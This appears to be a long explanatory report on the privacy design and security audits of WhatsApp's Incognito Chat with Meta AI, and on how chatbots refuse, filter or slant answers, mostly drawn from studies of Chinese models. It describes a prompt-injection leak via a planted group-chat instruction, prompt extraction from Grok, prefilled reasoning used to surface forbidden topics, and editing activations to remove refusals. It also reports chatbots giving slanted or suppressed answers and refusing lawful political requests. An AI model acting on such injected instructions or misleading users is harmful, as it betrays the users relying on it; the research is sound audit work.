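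The phone accepts the report only if the signatures lead back to AMD's root key, which is built into the app, and the random number matches. It also requires a signature from Cloudflare showing that Meta has entered the software in a log that Cloudflare keeps. If any check fails, the phone sends nothing.

If the checks succeed, the phone and the TEE agree on a temporary key that nobody else has, and the phone uses it to encrypt the request. A program in the TEE decrypts the request and passes it to the language model, which runs in another TEE that must pass similar checks. The answer returns to the phone encrypted.

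The TEE has no permanent storage, and Meta has switched off the feature that would let the model reuse calculations from earlier requests. The phone therefore has to send the conversation so far with every new question.

### What each party can learn

| Party | What it can learn | What the system hides from it |
|---|---|---|
| Fastly | The phone's IP address, and the size and timing of the encrypted traffic | The conversation |
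| Meta, outside the TEE | That an authorised user sent a request and, with some features, the IP address | The conversation, except for web searches |
| Cloudflare | Codes that identify Meta's software | All users' traffic |
| A search engine | The words of a web search | Who asked the question |

Web search is the main exception to the secrecy. If a question needs recent information, the model writes a search query and sends it out of the TEE in plain text, first to Meta and then to a search engine. Meta does not attach the user's identity, and it limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries. But if Oona Farrow, the pharmacist in the earlier example, asked for help, the model might search for "chemotherapy support group for pharmacists near Nether Sallow", which is only 61 characters long and could identify her. Users can see each query and can turn web search off.

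Meta's white paper also states that prompt injection cannot expose data to outsiders, because features built on Private Processing share data with nobody else. That claim is too strong for a chatbot with web search, which sends queries to a search engine, although an attacker would not normally see those queries. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) warns that data could also leak if a malicious member of a group chat planted an instruction that made a summary display a web address, as in the attacks on Copilot.

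In an Incognito Chat, unlike an encrypted chat between two people, one endpoint is a computer in Meta's data centre running software that Meta wrote. The user therefore depends on Meta's code, on chips from AMD and Nvidia, and on Fastly and Cloudflare. In *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, Christakis and Peter Swire call this "operator-blind processing" and consider it the closest equivalent to end-to-end encryption for a service that has to process text on a server.

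### Four flaws in the first version

Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine Private Processing before its launch. Six consultants did 12 weeks' worth of work on it in February 2025, with full access to the source code and working servers. In *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) list 28 issues, eight of them high severity. They found no sign that Meta could read messages during processing or kept them afterwards, but several flaws could have let an insider get around the protection.

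Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* explains four of the high-severity issues. One involved environment variables, the settings a program reads when it starts. The TEE loaded a file of these settings after the processor had measured the software, and nothing checked them. One of these settings can make a program load extra code, so a dishonest employee could have added code that copied every message to another server. The phone would still have received a valid report. Meta now allows only a fixed set of variables and restricts the characters in them.

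The measurement also left out the ACPI tables, which list a machine's hardware for the operating system. The hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines on a server, supplies these tables. Whoever runs the server controls the hypervisor, so the TEE has to keep it out. A malicious hypervisor could have listed a fake device with access to the TEE's memory and used it to read messages or encryption keys. Meta installed a new startup program that compares the tables with an expected code, and the measurement now includes that code.

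The third flaw was that WhatsApp relied on the firmware, the built-in software of AMD's chips, to report its own version number. AMD regularly releases security updates for this firmware, and researchers have shown how to extract keys from older versions. An attacker who controlled old firmware could have made it report a newer version. The app now checks the number against a certificate signed by AMD, which the firmware cannot forge, and rejects versions below a set minimum.

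The attestation report also was not tied to a particular connection. An attacker who broke into one TEE could have copied its report and keys and reused them on a fake server indefinitely. Users whose phones connected to that server would have sent it their messages. Meta fixed this by adding the phone's random number to the report.

### What Meta left open

Christakis and Swire write that Meta fixed all eight high-severity issues before the launch. The fix review in the full audit shows that Meta fixed six completely and two only in part. Of all 28 issues, Meta resolved 16, partly resolved four and left eight unresolved, all eight of low or informational severity.

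The first partly resolved issue is that an attestation report proves the software runs on a genuine AMD processor, but not that the processor belongs to Meta. An attacker who extracted the secret key from any such processor could forge convincing reports. The attacker would still have to get users' traffic to their own machine, which would probably require help inside Meta, because the phone encrypts its requests for Meta's gateway. Meta now records each approved processor in Cloudflare's log. Outsiders can check this log for processors with known problems, but cannot confirm that a listed processor is in Meta's data centre or that nobody has tampered with it.

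Outsiders also cannot rebuild the TEE's software from source code and check that they get the same program. They can study the finished program, but this is slower and they are more likely to miss something. Meta releases its programs to eligible researchers but keeps the models and system prompts private.

The system does not hide the length of the model's output, which is one of the issues Meta left unresolved. *Whisper Leak*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, used similar information to identify the topics of encrypted conversations. Meta considers the risk low because an attacker would learn very little and could not identify the users involved.

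### NCC Group's concerns

Meta also hired NCC Group, another security company, which spent 115 person-days on the system in the first half of 2025. Its team mostly reviewed source code, including the phone apps, encryption, TEEs and prompts. Bakos Lang and colleagues reported 21 findings. Meta fixed 16, accepted the risk of four and had not yet fixed the remaining one.

Phones used to get the gateway's encryption key from Meta, which could have given each person a different key and used it to recognise their requests. After one of those fixes, phones get the key from Fastly. Another flaw would have let an attacker keep using an old version of the TEE's software with known weaknesses, so log entries now expire.

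NCC Group concluded that nobody could realistically target an individual user unless Meta colluded with a company such as Fastly or Cloudflare. Both companies have contracts with Meta but not with WhatsApp's users, so the protection ultimately depends on their wanting to avoid the damage to their reputations if they were caught colluding. NCC Group also pointed to the "imperfect track record" of AMD's and Nvidia's technology, and said that users must trust Meta not to put anything malicious in code they cannot inspect.

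Both audits covered message summaries and took place about a year before Meta announced Incognito Chat. Meta releases a new version of the TEE's base software roughly every week, so the auditors' conclusions about particular code may no longer apply.

Cloudflare's log should help outsiders follow these changes. But TechRepublic reports that when the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the log in May 2026, 30 were still at their first entry number and ten had not started. This raises doubts about whether the outside check was working, though it doesn't show that Meta could read anyone's messages. Researchers may also receive programs late, because Meta may hold one back for about 90 days if it contains a security fix that another company has not yet announced. With weekly releases, researchers could then be about 13 versions behind.

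### Attacks on the hardware

A person who can physically open the server may be able to attack the TEE without changing its software. Christakis and Swire cite *TEE.fail*, in which Chuang, Seto and colleagues broke TEEs by intercepting the connection between a processor and its memory. Trail of Bits says researchers have published physical attacks on AMD's and Intel's TEEs, but it did not test any on Meta's servers.

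AMD's processors encrypt a TEE's main memory, but they control access to it through a table that has no cryptographic protection. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that a skilled attacker could build custom memory chips and change the table. The attacker could also disturb a chip's power supply or timing to make it skip a check, which is called a glitch attack. Because hardware attacks require physical access, special equipment and a lot of expertise, NCC Group considered them infeasible as long as Meta logged the identity of each processor.

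Meta acknowledges that the Nvidia processors running the language model have unencrypted memory and, when a model needs several processors, unencrypted links between them. It argues that the links are too fast to intercept easily and that nobody currently sells equipment for doing so. This makes an attack difficult today but does not rule one out.

According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), anyone who uses a TEE in the cloud has to trust the cloud company to guard the hardware. With Private Processing, that company is Meta, which the TEE is supposed to keep out. Hess and colleagues therefore recommended seals that show whether anyone has opened a server, and records of who has handled each processor.

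Anonymous routing limits the damage from a single compromised machine. Suppose the system had 1,000 machines, an insider had broken into one, and each session went to a machine at random. Each of a user's sessions would have a 0.1% chance of reaching that machine, and after 100 sessions the chance that at least one had reached it would be 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. The insider could read about one in every thousand conversations, but would not know which belonged to that user unless the text revealed it.

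### Apple's and Google's systems

Apple introduced a similar system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. It handles requests that are too demanding for the model on the user's Apple device. According to *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), Apple promises that it never stores users' data, uses the data only to answer the request, and lets outsiders verify this. It has published part of the source code. The model is hard to study independently because Apple offers no chatbot or programming interface for it.

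Private Cloud Compute originally ran only on Apple's own chips and in its data centres. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run on Google's servers, with Intel and Nvidia processors. Apple keeps a log of every Google machine it uses. For the parts that could leak users' data, it requires attestation from at least two independent suppliers, so a key stolen from one supplier's chip should not be enough to fake a secure server. Meta's system lacks an equivalent safeguard for the AMD keys. Apple also promises to publish all the programs and give researchers access to working servers, but it said in June that it would introduce the full protections gradually.

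Google launched its own system, Private AI Compute, in 2025. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) groups it with Apple's and Meta's, but notes that the three differ in what they guarantee and how far outsiders can inspect them. Smaller companies such as Tinfoil and Venice also offer chatbots or models in TEEs, and Anthropic has published a design for such a system.

### Moderation inside the enclave

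Filters can still run inside the TEE, or enclave. Bakos Lang and colleagues describe a second model that checks each summary against Meta's standards. According to Christakis and Swire, Meta also runs classifiers on prompts and answers. A model or filter inside the TEE can refuse a request, and the phone receives the refusal encrypted like any other answer.

Meta cannot see which requests the filters refused. It also hides the size of the traffic between the TEE's main program and the classifiers, because an observer might infer the classifiers' decisions from it. Meta can choose how strict the filters are and test them with its own prompts, but it cannot review real conversations to measure how often they block harmless questions or miss dangerous ones.

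Christakis and Swire expect the filters to miss much the same things as those in an ordinary chatbot, such as a harmful request disguised as fiction or spread over many messages. They add that Meta can temporarily block someone who repeatedly tries to get around the filters. Such a block seems unlikely to outlast a session unless the app on the phone enforces it, since the TEE keeps no records and does not know who the user is.

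Users can still send Meta a conversation by reporting it. WhatsApp also lets them export a record of what they sent to Private Processing, what came back and which software handled it. This record is off by default.

Outside researchers can test Incognito Chat's restrictions much as they test other chatbots, because they only need their own questions and the answers they get. The log adds some protection against secret changes, since Meta has to log codes for the filters' thresholds and the system prompts, including any different prompt it gives to one group of users. But the log does not reveal the text of the prompts, so researchers still have to infer the rules from the chatbot's answers.

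### Child safety, police and liability

If the system works as described, Meta's staff cannot review the conversations and the company cannot use them for training or advertising. A court order like the one in the New York Times case could not make Meta preserve text that it never receives. A government might order Meta to change the software, but phones would reject the new version unless it appeared in the log.

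The same design prevents Meta from noticing that a user is planning violence or abusing a child. OpenAI could alert the FBI in the Palm Beach case because it could read the user's messages. Meta could not do this for an Incognito Chat unless somebody reported the conversation. Dallas Express' *WhatsApp's New Incognito Chat With Meta AI Promises Privacy* notes that Meta announced no new measures against child predators specifically for this mode. WhatsApp's general ban on child exploitation still applies, but it is hard to enforce without access to the conversations.

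Christakis and Swire expect police forces to revive the "going dark" argument that encryption deprives investigators of evidence. They answer that police now have more information than ever from other sources, such as location records, cloud backups and data about who contacts whom. This is a good answer when police already have a suspect, but a weaker one when someone has described a plan only to a chatbot, because location records would give police no reason to look for that person.

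It is debatable whether this is just the old argument about encrypted messaging. WhatsApp only carries the messages between friends, but in a chat with Meta AI, Meta's own product writes half of the conversation, and Meta cannot check what it wrote. But as with messaging, the company chose to encrypt, users chose the encrypted service, and unencrypted alternatives remain available. Christakis and Swire think the central question in both cases is whether the benefits to investigators justify exposing the conversations of everyone else, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

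On 8 May 2026, less than a week before it announced Incognito Chat, Meta withdrew optional end-to-end encryption from Instagram's direct messages. It said few people used the option, but some commentators suspected pressure from police and child-safety groups.

The design may also protect Meta in court. Recent lawsuits against chatbot companies over suicides and violence depend largely on what the company knew or should have known. A company that monitors conversations closely creates evidence that it knew of a danger, whereas Meta would have no record of what an Incognito Chat user wrote. Christakis and Swire call this "no knowledge, no liability", though they accept that people could still sue Meta for failing to anticipate the harm. They conclude that accountability would have to focus on how the company designed the model and its filters.

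The missing records could make such a case harder to prove. If a chatbot encouraged someone to harm themselves, the family might have no transcript unless the user had taken screenshots or switched on the exportable record beforehand. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* raises the question of who can scrutinise a system when even its owner cannot see what users asked. Outside testers can show that a chatbot is capable of giving dangerous answers, but not how often real users receive them.

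### Conversations without memory

Incognito Chat cannot recall earlier sessions, so a user who returns with a question about an illness has to explain the illness again. Other chatbots' temporary chats have the same drawback, but their providers still receive the text. People who want a chatbot to remember their circumstances have to use a mode that Meta can read, or another service.

Meta could perhaps add memory without gaining access to it. Christakis and Swire suggest storing it on the user's device. The phone already sends the conversation so far to the TEE with each question, and it could keep notes from old chats and send them the same way. Anyone who unlocked the phone might then be able to read those notes, which the present design prevents by deleting the conversation.

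Deletion is also a problem for organisations that have to keep records. TechRepublic points out that Meta's announcement did not mention audit logs or a way to preserve messages for a lawsuit. TechRepublic advises businesses to get answers in writing before letting employees use the mode for sensitive work.

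## How a chatbot refuses, deletes or rewrites an answer

Companies rarely publish all the rules that restrict their chatbots, so outsiders have to infer them from the answers. A restriction can come from the training data, later training that teaches the model to refuse, the system prompt, the choice of search sources, or filters on the input and output, and each of these leaves different signs.

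| Layer | What the user sees | How an auditor can test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A normal answer with a slant or a gap | Ask the same question in several languages, or train a copy of an open-weight model on the suspect material |
| Training to refuse | An apology or evasion, often in varying words | Run the model's published weights without the company's software |
| System prompt | A normal answer, or a refusal that begins overnight | Ask for the prompt, or compare the app with the same model used without it |
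| Search sources | An answer that cites only some of the available sources | Paste a missing source into the chat and ask again |
| Filters | An error, a fixed sentence or an answer that disappears | Look for error codes, and for identical wording after unrelated questions |

These tests narrow down the cause but rarely prove it. If a chatbot suddenly stops discussing a subject, the company may have changed the system prompt or replaced the model.

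### Slant from the training data

A model can pick up a government's view of events even if its developer never intended it to. For *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text used to train language models. More than 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, matched either news that the Chinese state had scripted or articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party study app. The share was much higher among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders and political institutions. State media can also make up more of the text in languages with little material online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts state media's share of Uyghur web data at 17.8%.

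Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving an open-weight model extra training on the scripted news. Its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable. Training on other state media had a smaller effect, and ordinary Chinese web pages had the smallest.

Outsiders cannot retrain most commercial models, so the researchers asked several of them the same questions in Chinese and English. Human raters who compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions about China judged the Chinese version more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. For other questions, their choices were close to chance. Across 37 countries, models tended to give more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This is only a correlation, but the training experiment makes it plausible that state media is part of the cause.

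A developer can also choose its training data for political reasons. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) cites a Chinese regulator's report that the developer Baichuan had stopped using "questionable data sources". Users see no sign of such a choice, and the model cannot base an answer on text it was never trained on.

### The Grok instruction

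In February 2025, an X user asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on the platform and told it to print the instructions it was following. According to eWeek, the instructions it printed included "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Musk owns both X and xAI, the company that makes Grok.

The Decoder reported that the order was in Grok's search instructions. It therefore combined two layers, the system prompt and web search, because a line in the prompt directed Grok to disregard certain sources after a search had found them. xAI had not retrained the model or removed any articles from the web. Someone who asked the same question without also asking to see Grok's instructions would have received a normal-looking answer.

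Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed that the instruction was real. According to Fortune, he said an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that the change was not in line with xAI's values, that the company reversed it as soon as users pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved.

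Outsiders cannot easily check Babuschkin's account of who made the change and why. Even if it is correct, one employee was able to change a widely used chatbot's answers without a review. Windows Central quotes him as saying that "the system is working as it should" and that he was glad xAI kept its prompts open, though that openness helped only after a user thought to ask.

xAI changed the prompt again in July 2025, this time telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, describes the complaints that followed. An instruction like this can alter answers on many subjects without naming any of them, so an auditor who searched the prompt for forbidden names would miss it.

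### Filters and deleted conversations

A filter is often easier to recognise because it interrupts the conversation. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will assist with information operations, included 200 prompts with claims critical of China that also appear in mainstream Western reporting. When the researchers sent them to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the company's software rejected 55 with a content-filter error, not counting the model's own refusals.

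Some filters also remove text already on the screen. Pan and Xu found that certain questions made Baidu's Ernie Bot suggest changing the topic and starting a new conversation. The old conversation then disappeared from the chat history, leaving the user with no record of the question or any earlier answers. Auditors who send questions through a developer interface may never see this, because the deletion happens in the consumer app. Pan and Xu warn that companies may also suspend accounts after repeated blocked questions, though their study did not test this.

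### Hard and soft censorship

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between hard and soft censorship. In hard censorship, the user gets only a refusal, an error or an off-topic reply. In soft censorship, the chatbot answers but leaves out important facts, which can slant the answer. The paper uses "censorship" loosely for both, without requiring proof that anyone intended it.

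They divide refusals into three kinds:

- An **error refusal** is an error message from the software in place of an answer.
- A **canned refusal** is a fixed text that replaces the model's answer. The researchers identify it by finding exactly the same words in response to many different questions.
- A **generated refusal** is one that the model writes itself, so the wording varies.

Errors and canned texts suggest a filter, while generated refusals suggest that the model learned to refuse in training. Identical wording does not prove that a filter wrote the text, because a model can also learn a stock sentence in training. Researchers who ran DeepSeek's published weights repeatedly got the same apology.

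### Fourteen models and 2,371 political figures

Noels and colleagues tested 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel. They asked the models for information about 2,371 political figures, including politicians, diplomats, military personnel and activists, in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish, the six official languages of the United Nations. They questioned each model only in the languages it officially supported. Another model compared every answer with the person's Wikipedia page and marked it as a match, a mismatch or a refusal.

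Only 3.3% of the 156,486 answers (about 5,200) were refusals, but the refusals were unevenly spread. The two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT said only that many websites had information on the topic and linked to a search engine. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others, though both refused most often in Arabic.

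Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused more often than any other Western model, especially when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. It refused much less with the filters off, but the two settings ran on different versions of Gemini, so some of the difference could come from the change of version.

Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese than in other languages. Training data could explain this. Noels and colleagues cite earlier research in which Western models avoided topics banned in China when asked in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, but not in Traditional Chinese, which is standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

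The kinds of refusal also differed between companies. Only DeepSeek and Gemini returned errors. GigaChat, YandexGPT and, rarely, Baidu's Wenxiaoyan used canned texts. All the models generated some refusals themselves.

Soft censorship was harder to measure because nobody can say exactly what a complete answer must contain. The researchers therefore compared the models' answers with one another. They counted an omission when an answer left out a particular crime, human-rights abuse or achievement that at least 80% of the models describing that person had mentioned. For example, GPT-4o left out at least one such crime for 9% of the 310 people from developed countries other than the United States whom enough models accused.

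This method can count disagreement as censorship. Most of the models were Western, so a Russian or Chinese model could score badly just for differing from the majority. The models' answers agreed on a crime for only nine of the 57 people born in China, too few for firm conclusions. Claude, Wenxiaoyan and YandexGPT had high omission rates, but they also wrote the shortest answers, less than half the length of DeepSeek's on average.

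### DeepSeek's reasoning and its answers

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can also look for omissions by comparing the reasoning with the answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara did this in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025). They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles that Chinese authorities have suppressed, and asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each one. They sent the prompts through DeepSeek's own developer service in February and March 2025.

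DeepSeek returned neither reasoning nor an answer for 12 topics (1.9%). Four produced the error "Content Exists Risk" and eight produced an empty reply. For another 72 topics (about 11%), the reasoning addressed the question but the answer contained none of its key words. Most of these answers concerned criticism of the government or calls for collective action. Topics about law, politics and history produced the most suppression, and those about technology and the environment produced none.

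The researchers also tried to reconstruct the answers R1 might have given by passing its reasoning to another DeepSeek model, then compared the results with R1's real answers. The real answers often left out words such as "transparency", "objective" and "government", and more often used words common in the Communist Party's newspaper, such as "innovation" and "enhance".

The 72 off-topic answers are stronger evidence of censorship than the word counts. Two models can word the same reasoning differently without censorship, and "innovation" is common in harmless writing. The comparison with ordinary topics is limited by its sample of 20 non-sensitive prompts. None produced an off-topic answer, but if 11% of ordinary answers went off topic, a sample of 20 would still contain none about 9% of the time.

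The model's reasoning can be slanted too. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on Taiwan's sovereignty and found that R1's reasoning already included the official line that Taiwan had always been part of China. R1 passed none of the ten questions in Chinese, while an earlier DeepSeek model without this kind of reasoning passed five. If the reasoning and the answer are both slanted, comparing them won't expose the slant.

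### The search for forbidden topics

An audit with a fixed list of questions can find only the restrictions its designers expected. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) instead had models help produce the list of topics. They wrote the opening of a model's reasoning, such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes", and let the model continue. They then used each topic it named to prompt for more.

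A model could make up such a list, so the researchers tested each topic separately. They had the model write six requests about the topic and then respond to them, and counted the topic as forbidden if the model refused at least half the time. They checked the method on Tulu 3, whose developers have published its safety training. The search found about 30 of the 36 kinds of request that Tulu had learned to refuse. Asking Tulu directly for a list found 28, so the more elaborate method added little in this test.

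It made a much larger difference with a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Direct questions did not reveal the model's restrictions on Chinese politics, but the search found refusals on Taiwan, Tibet, human rights, protests and the Covid-19 pandemic. DeepSeek had made this version by retraining Meta's Llama 3.3, which answered questions on all these subjects. The refusals must have come from the retraining, although DeepSeek may not have planned each one.

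In many of the refusals, the model opened its reasoning, closed it at once without writing anything, and apologised. Rager and colleagues used 150 refusals and 150 answers to check how well this cut-off reasoning predicted a refusal. It occurred in 96% of the refusals (about 144) but also in about 96 of the answers, so only 60% of the responses with cut-off reasoning were refusals. Some of those answers were short and harmless, while others were longer and repeated official Chinese positions.

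Cutting off the model's reasoning rarely causes a refusal by itself. When the researchers cut it off on 100 harmless questions, the model refused only three, including one about types of tea. An auditor can use cut-off reasoning to choose which answers to examine, but should not count it as censorship.

### Tests of newer models

Pan and Xu (2026) tested nine models released up to 2025. They asked each one 145 questions about Chinese politics, typically in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

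DeepSeek's 36% refusal rate in Pan and Xu's study is not directly comparable with the 1.9% that Qiu and colleagues found, because the two studies used different questions and defined refusal differently. Pan and Xu counted short replies with phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot", while Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and empty replies.

Current models also vary widely in how they treat claims critical of China. *InfoOps Bench* compared how often 19 models complied with prompts about these claims and with prompts about harmless ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless prompts but only 18% of those critical of China. Kimi K3's rate was 64 percentage points lower for claims critical of China. The drop was less than ten points for ten models, and Claude Opus 5 complied more often when the claims were critical of China (83%, compared with 70%).

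In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) screened 46 models with 32 pairs of questions. Each pair matched a sensitive Chinese subject with a similar Western one. For example, one pair matched the Tiananmen Square killings with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio. Of the 38 models with usable results, Baidu's Ernie and a small Qwen model had the largest gap between the two kinds of question, at 74 points. Amazon's Nova had a gap of 38 points, which Frank could not explain. The models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had little or no gap.

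Frank's first attempt used only eight pairs and gave very different results. One Kimi model's gap was 88 points with eight pairs but nine points with 32, and a DeepSeek model's 75-point gap disappeared with 32. With eight questions, one changed answer moves the refusal rate by 12.5 points, so a journalist who tries a handful of prompts can easily get a misleading result.

Counting refusals can also make a model look more open than it is. Frank put 16 sensitive questions in Chinese to several generations of Qwen. One 2024 model refused one question, a 2025 model refused four and two 2026 models refused none. But an AI judge gave the 2026 models' answers the highest possible score for repeating the Communist Party's position. This is weak evidence of a trend because the sample is small. In a related test, AI judges also agreed with a human on detailed labels only slightly more than half the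 time.

The same pattern appears in a larger study, *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which ran 21,708 trials on nine models that can describe images. Across four generations of Qwen, refusals became rarer while answers that advanced the Chinese government's account became more common. Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of such an answer, including in the two models from outside China. Two AI judges labelled the answers, and on a sample of 200 their labels largely matched those of human experts.

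The Qwen models differed in size and design as well as age, so the study does not prove that Alibaba decided to replace refusals with slanted answers. Whatever the cause of the change, a user who gets a fluent answer calling detention camps training centres has less reason to look elsewhere than one who gets a refusal.

### What remains when the weights run locally

People who run an open-weight model on their own computers, rather than through the provider's service, write the system prompt, choose the search sources and decide whether to add filters. They cannot get an error like Moonshot's, because the program that produces it runs on Moonshot's servers. But every copy of the model includes the effects of training, because they are in the parameters.

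Frank ran several small models in this way and had people review 128 answers to sensitive questions in Chinese, 32 from each of four models. The reviewers found official propaganda in 94% of the answers from a Qwen model and 78% of those from a small version of DeepSeek-R1, although neither model refused a question. GLM-4, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, answered accurately 88% of the time, so Chinese origin alone is a poor guide to how a model will answer.

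Developers can try to retrain a model to stop refusing. Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions about Chinese politics and released the result as R1-1776. Rager and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter version answered them. But a compressed version of the same model refused ten groups of topics that the full version discussed, and it again apologised when asked about Tiananmen Square.

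The compression, called quantisation, saves memory by storing each parameter with fewer digits, here eight bits instead of 16. Developers expect this to make a model cheaper to run without changing its behaviour much. But the small rounding errors brought the old refusals back, which suggests that the retraining had suppressed the model's tendency to refuse without removing it.

A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had tested the full version but was serving customers the compressed one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. An audit has to test the exact version people use, because even a change meant only to save money can affect what the model refuses.

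Another approach edits the model's calculations directly. While a model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. Frank averaged these numbers for politically sensitive questions and for ordinary ones, took the difference, and removed that component from the model while it answered. Frank concludes that this removes the censorship in most models, but the results for three of the four models he edited are weaker than that suggests. Across those three, accurate answers rose from 47% to 53% and evasive ones fell from 19% to 12.5%, a change of two answers out of 32 in each case.

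The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing, but 39% of its answers described the wrong event. Some described Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen Square.

### Could a refusal be ignorance or caution?

A model might refuse because it doesn't know the answer, or because its developer made it careful about all controversial subjects. Noels and colleagues found that some of the refusals they recorded were statements that the model did not know the person. Pan and Xu's list of refusal phrases also includes "I do not know", so their censorship rates could include cases where the model lacked the information.

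The two studies also treat false answers differently. In Pan and Xu's study, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. Pan and Xu count a completely wrong answer as a possible sign of censorship because it keeps the correct information from the user. Noels and colleagues exclude such answers, since a company is unlikely to make its model invent things on purpose. Excluding them is safer for measuring deliberate restrictions, but it would miss some of the harm to users.

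Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, designed an experiment that largely rules out ignorance. They asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, such as writing a statement or organising a petition. Each request came in three versions that were identical except for the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often the models refused in English:

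| Models | Request about China | Request about a foreign democracy | Request about a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but refused when the cities were Chinese. Lack of knowledge cannot explain the difference, because the advice required was the same. The Chinese models also helped with most requests set in an invented town, although they had no information about its politics.

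A model from Zhipu also refused questions in Chinese that it evidently had the information to answer. It answered all 32 of Frank's sensitive questions in English but refused nearly a fifth of a similar set in Chinese, including questions about Tiananmen Square.

General caution also doesn't explain the gap well, since a model wary of all politics would have refused the foreign and fictional requests about as often. Caution about China may explain part of it. The American models also refused more when the request concerned China, and a developer could reasonably worry about helping someone organise a petition where organisers risk arrest. That concern applies much less to rallying support for the government, yet the Chinese models refused 54% of such requests, averaged over all three settings.

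The Chinese models also did not simply mistake criticism for mobilisation. Liu and colleagues asked them to label the requests instead of carrying them out. The three models that never refused this task correctly labelled 95% of the requests for plain criticism as involving no mobilisation. In the main experiment, the Chinese models had refused 42% of such requests.

When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between requests about China and those about other countries shrank by 42 points, partly because the models often avoided the task without openly refusing. They sent the user to official channels or gave heavily qualified advice in 23% of their Chinese answers, compared with 2% in English. Even when the researchers counted these evasions as refusals, the gap remained smaller than in English.

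Liu and colleagues' experiment shows that the restriction depends on the country, but not who introduced it. Chinese law requires providers to restrict politically sensitive content, which makes deliberate training or filtering a likely cause. Censorship could also contribute indirectly, through the training data. Pan and Xu point out that decades of censorship have removed many protests and dissidents from the Chinese web, so a model trained on what remains may lack information about them.

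## Rules set by governments, developers and platforms

Laws, court orders and company policies sometimes reveal who ordered a restriction, though few of them tell a developer exactly what to change.

*That Violates My Policies* (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi, 2025) ranks six jurisdictions by how well their laws protect speech that involves generative AI. The United States scored 93.8%, the European Union 91.3%, Brazil 85.8%, South Korea 70.0%, India 58.5% and China 12.0%. The researchers work for The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University that campaigns for strong protection of expression. People who put more weight on preventing harm might score the same laws differently.

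### China: tests before launch

The Chinese government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to chatbots that companies offer to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires these services to uphold the "core socialist values", a list of 12 official ideals that includes patriotism, harmony and freedom. The list gives programmers little guidance, but the bans that follow it are more specific. They cover content that incites subversion, damages the country's image or encourages separatism.

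Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. A Chinese standards committee set out what the assessment involves in February 2024, in a technical document called TC260-003. It lists 31 risks, from undermining national unity to infringing copyright, and requires developers to prepare three sets of test questions:

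| Test | Minimum number of questions | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | At least 90% of sampled answers are acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | The model refuses at least 95% of a sample |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | The model refuses no more than 5% of a sample |

Before training, the developer samples each source of data and has to reject any in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy". It also needs a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords for filtering. A national standard with similar requirements took effect in November 2025.

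The third test prevents a developer from passing by making the model refuse all political questions. Its questions must cover China's political system, history and national heroes, and the model must give acceptable answers to them. This gives developers a reason to replace refusals with the official account, which may help explain the change in newer Qwen models.

A developer that discovers illegal content after launch must stop the chatbot from producing it, correct the model (for instance through further training), and report the matter to the authorities. Officials can also require the developer to explain the training data and the algorithm.

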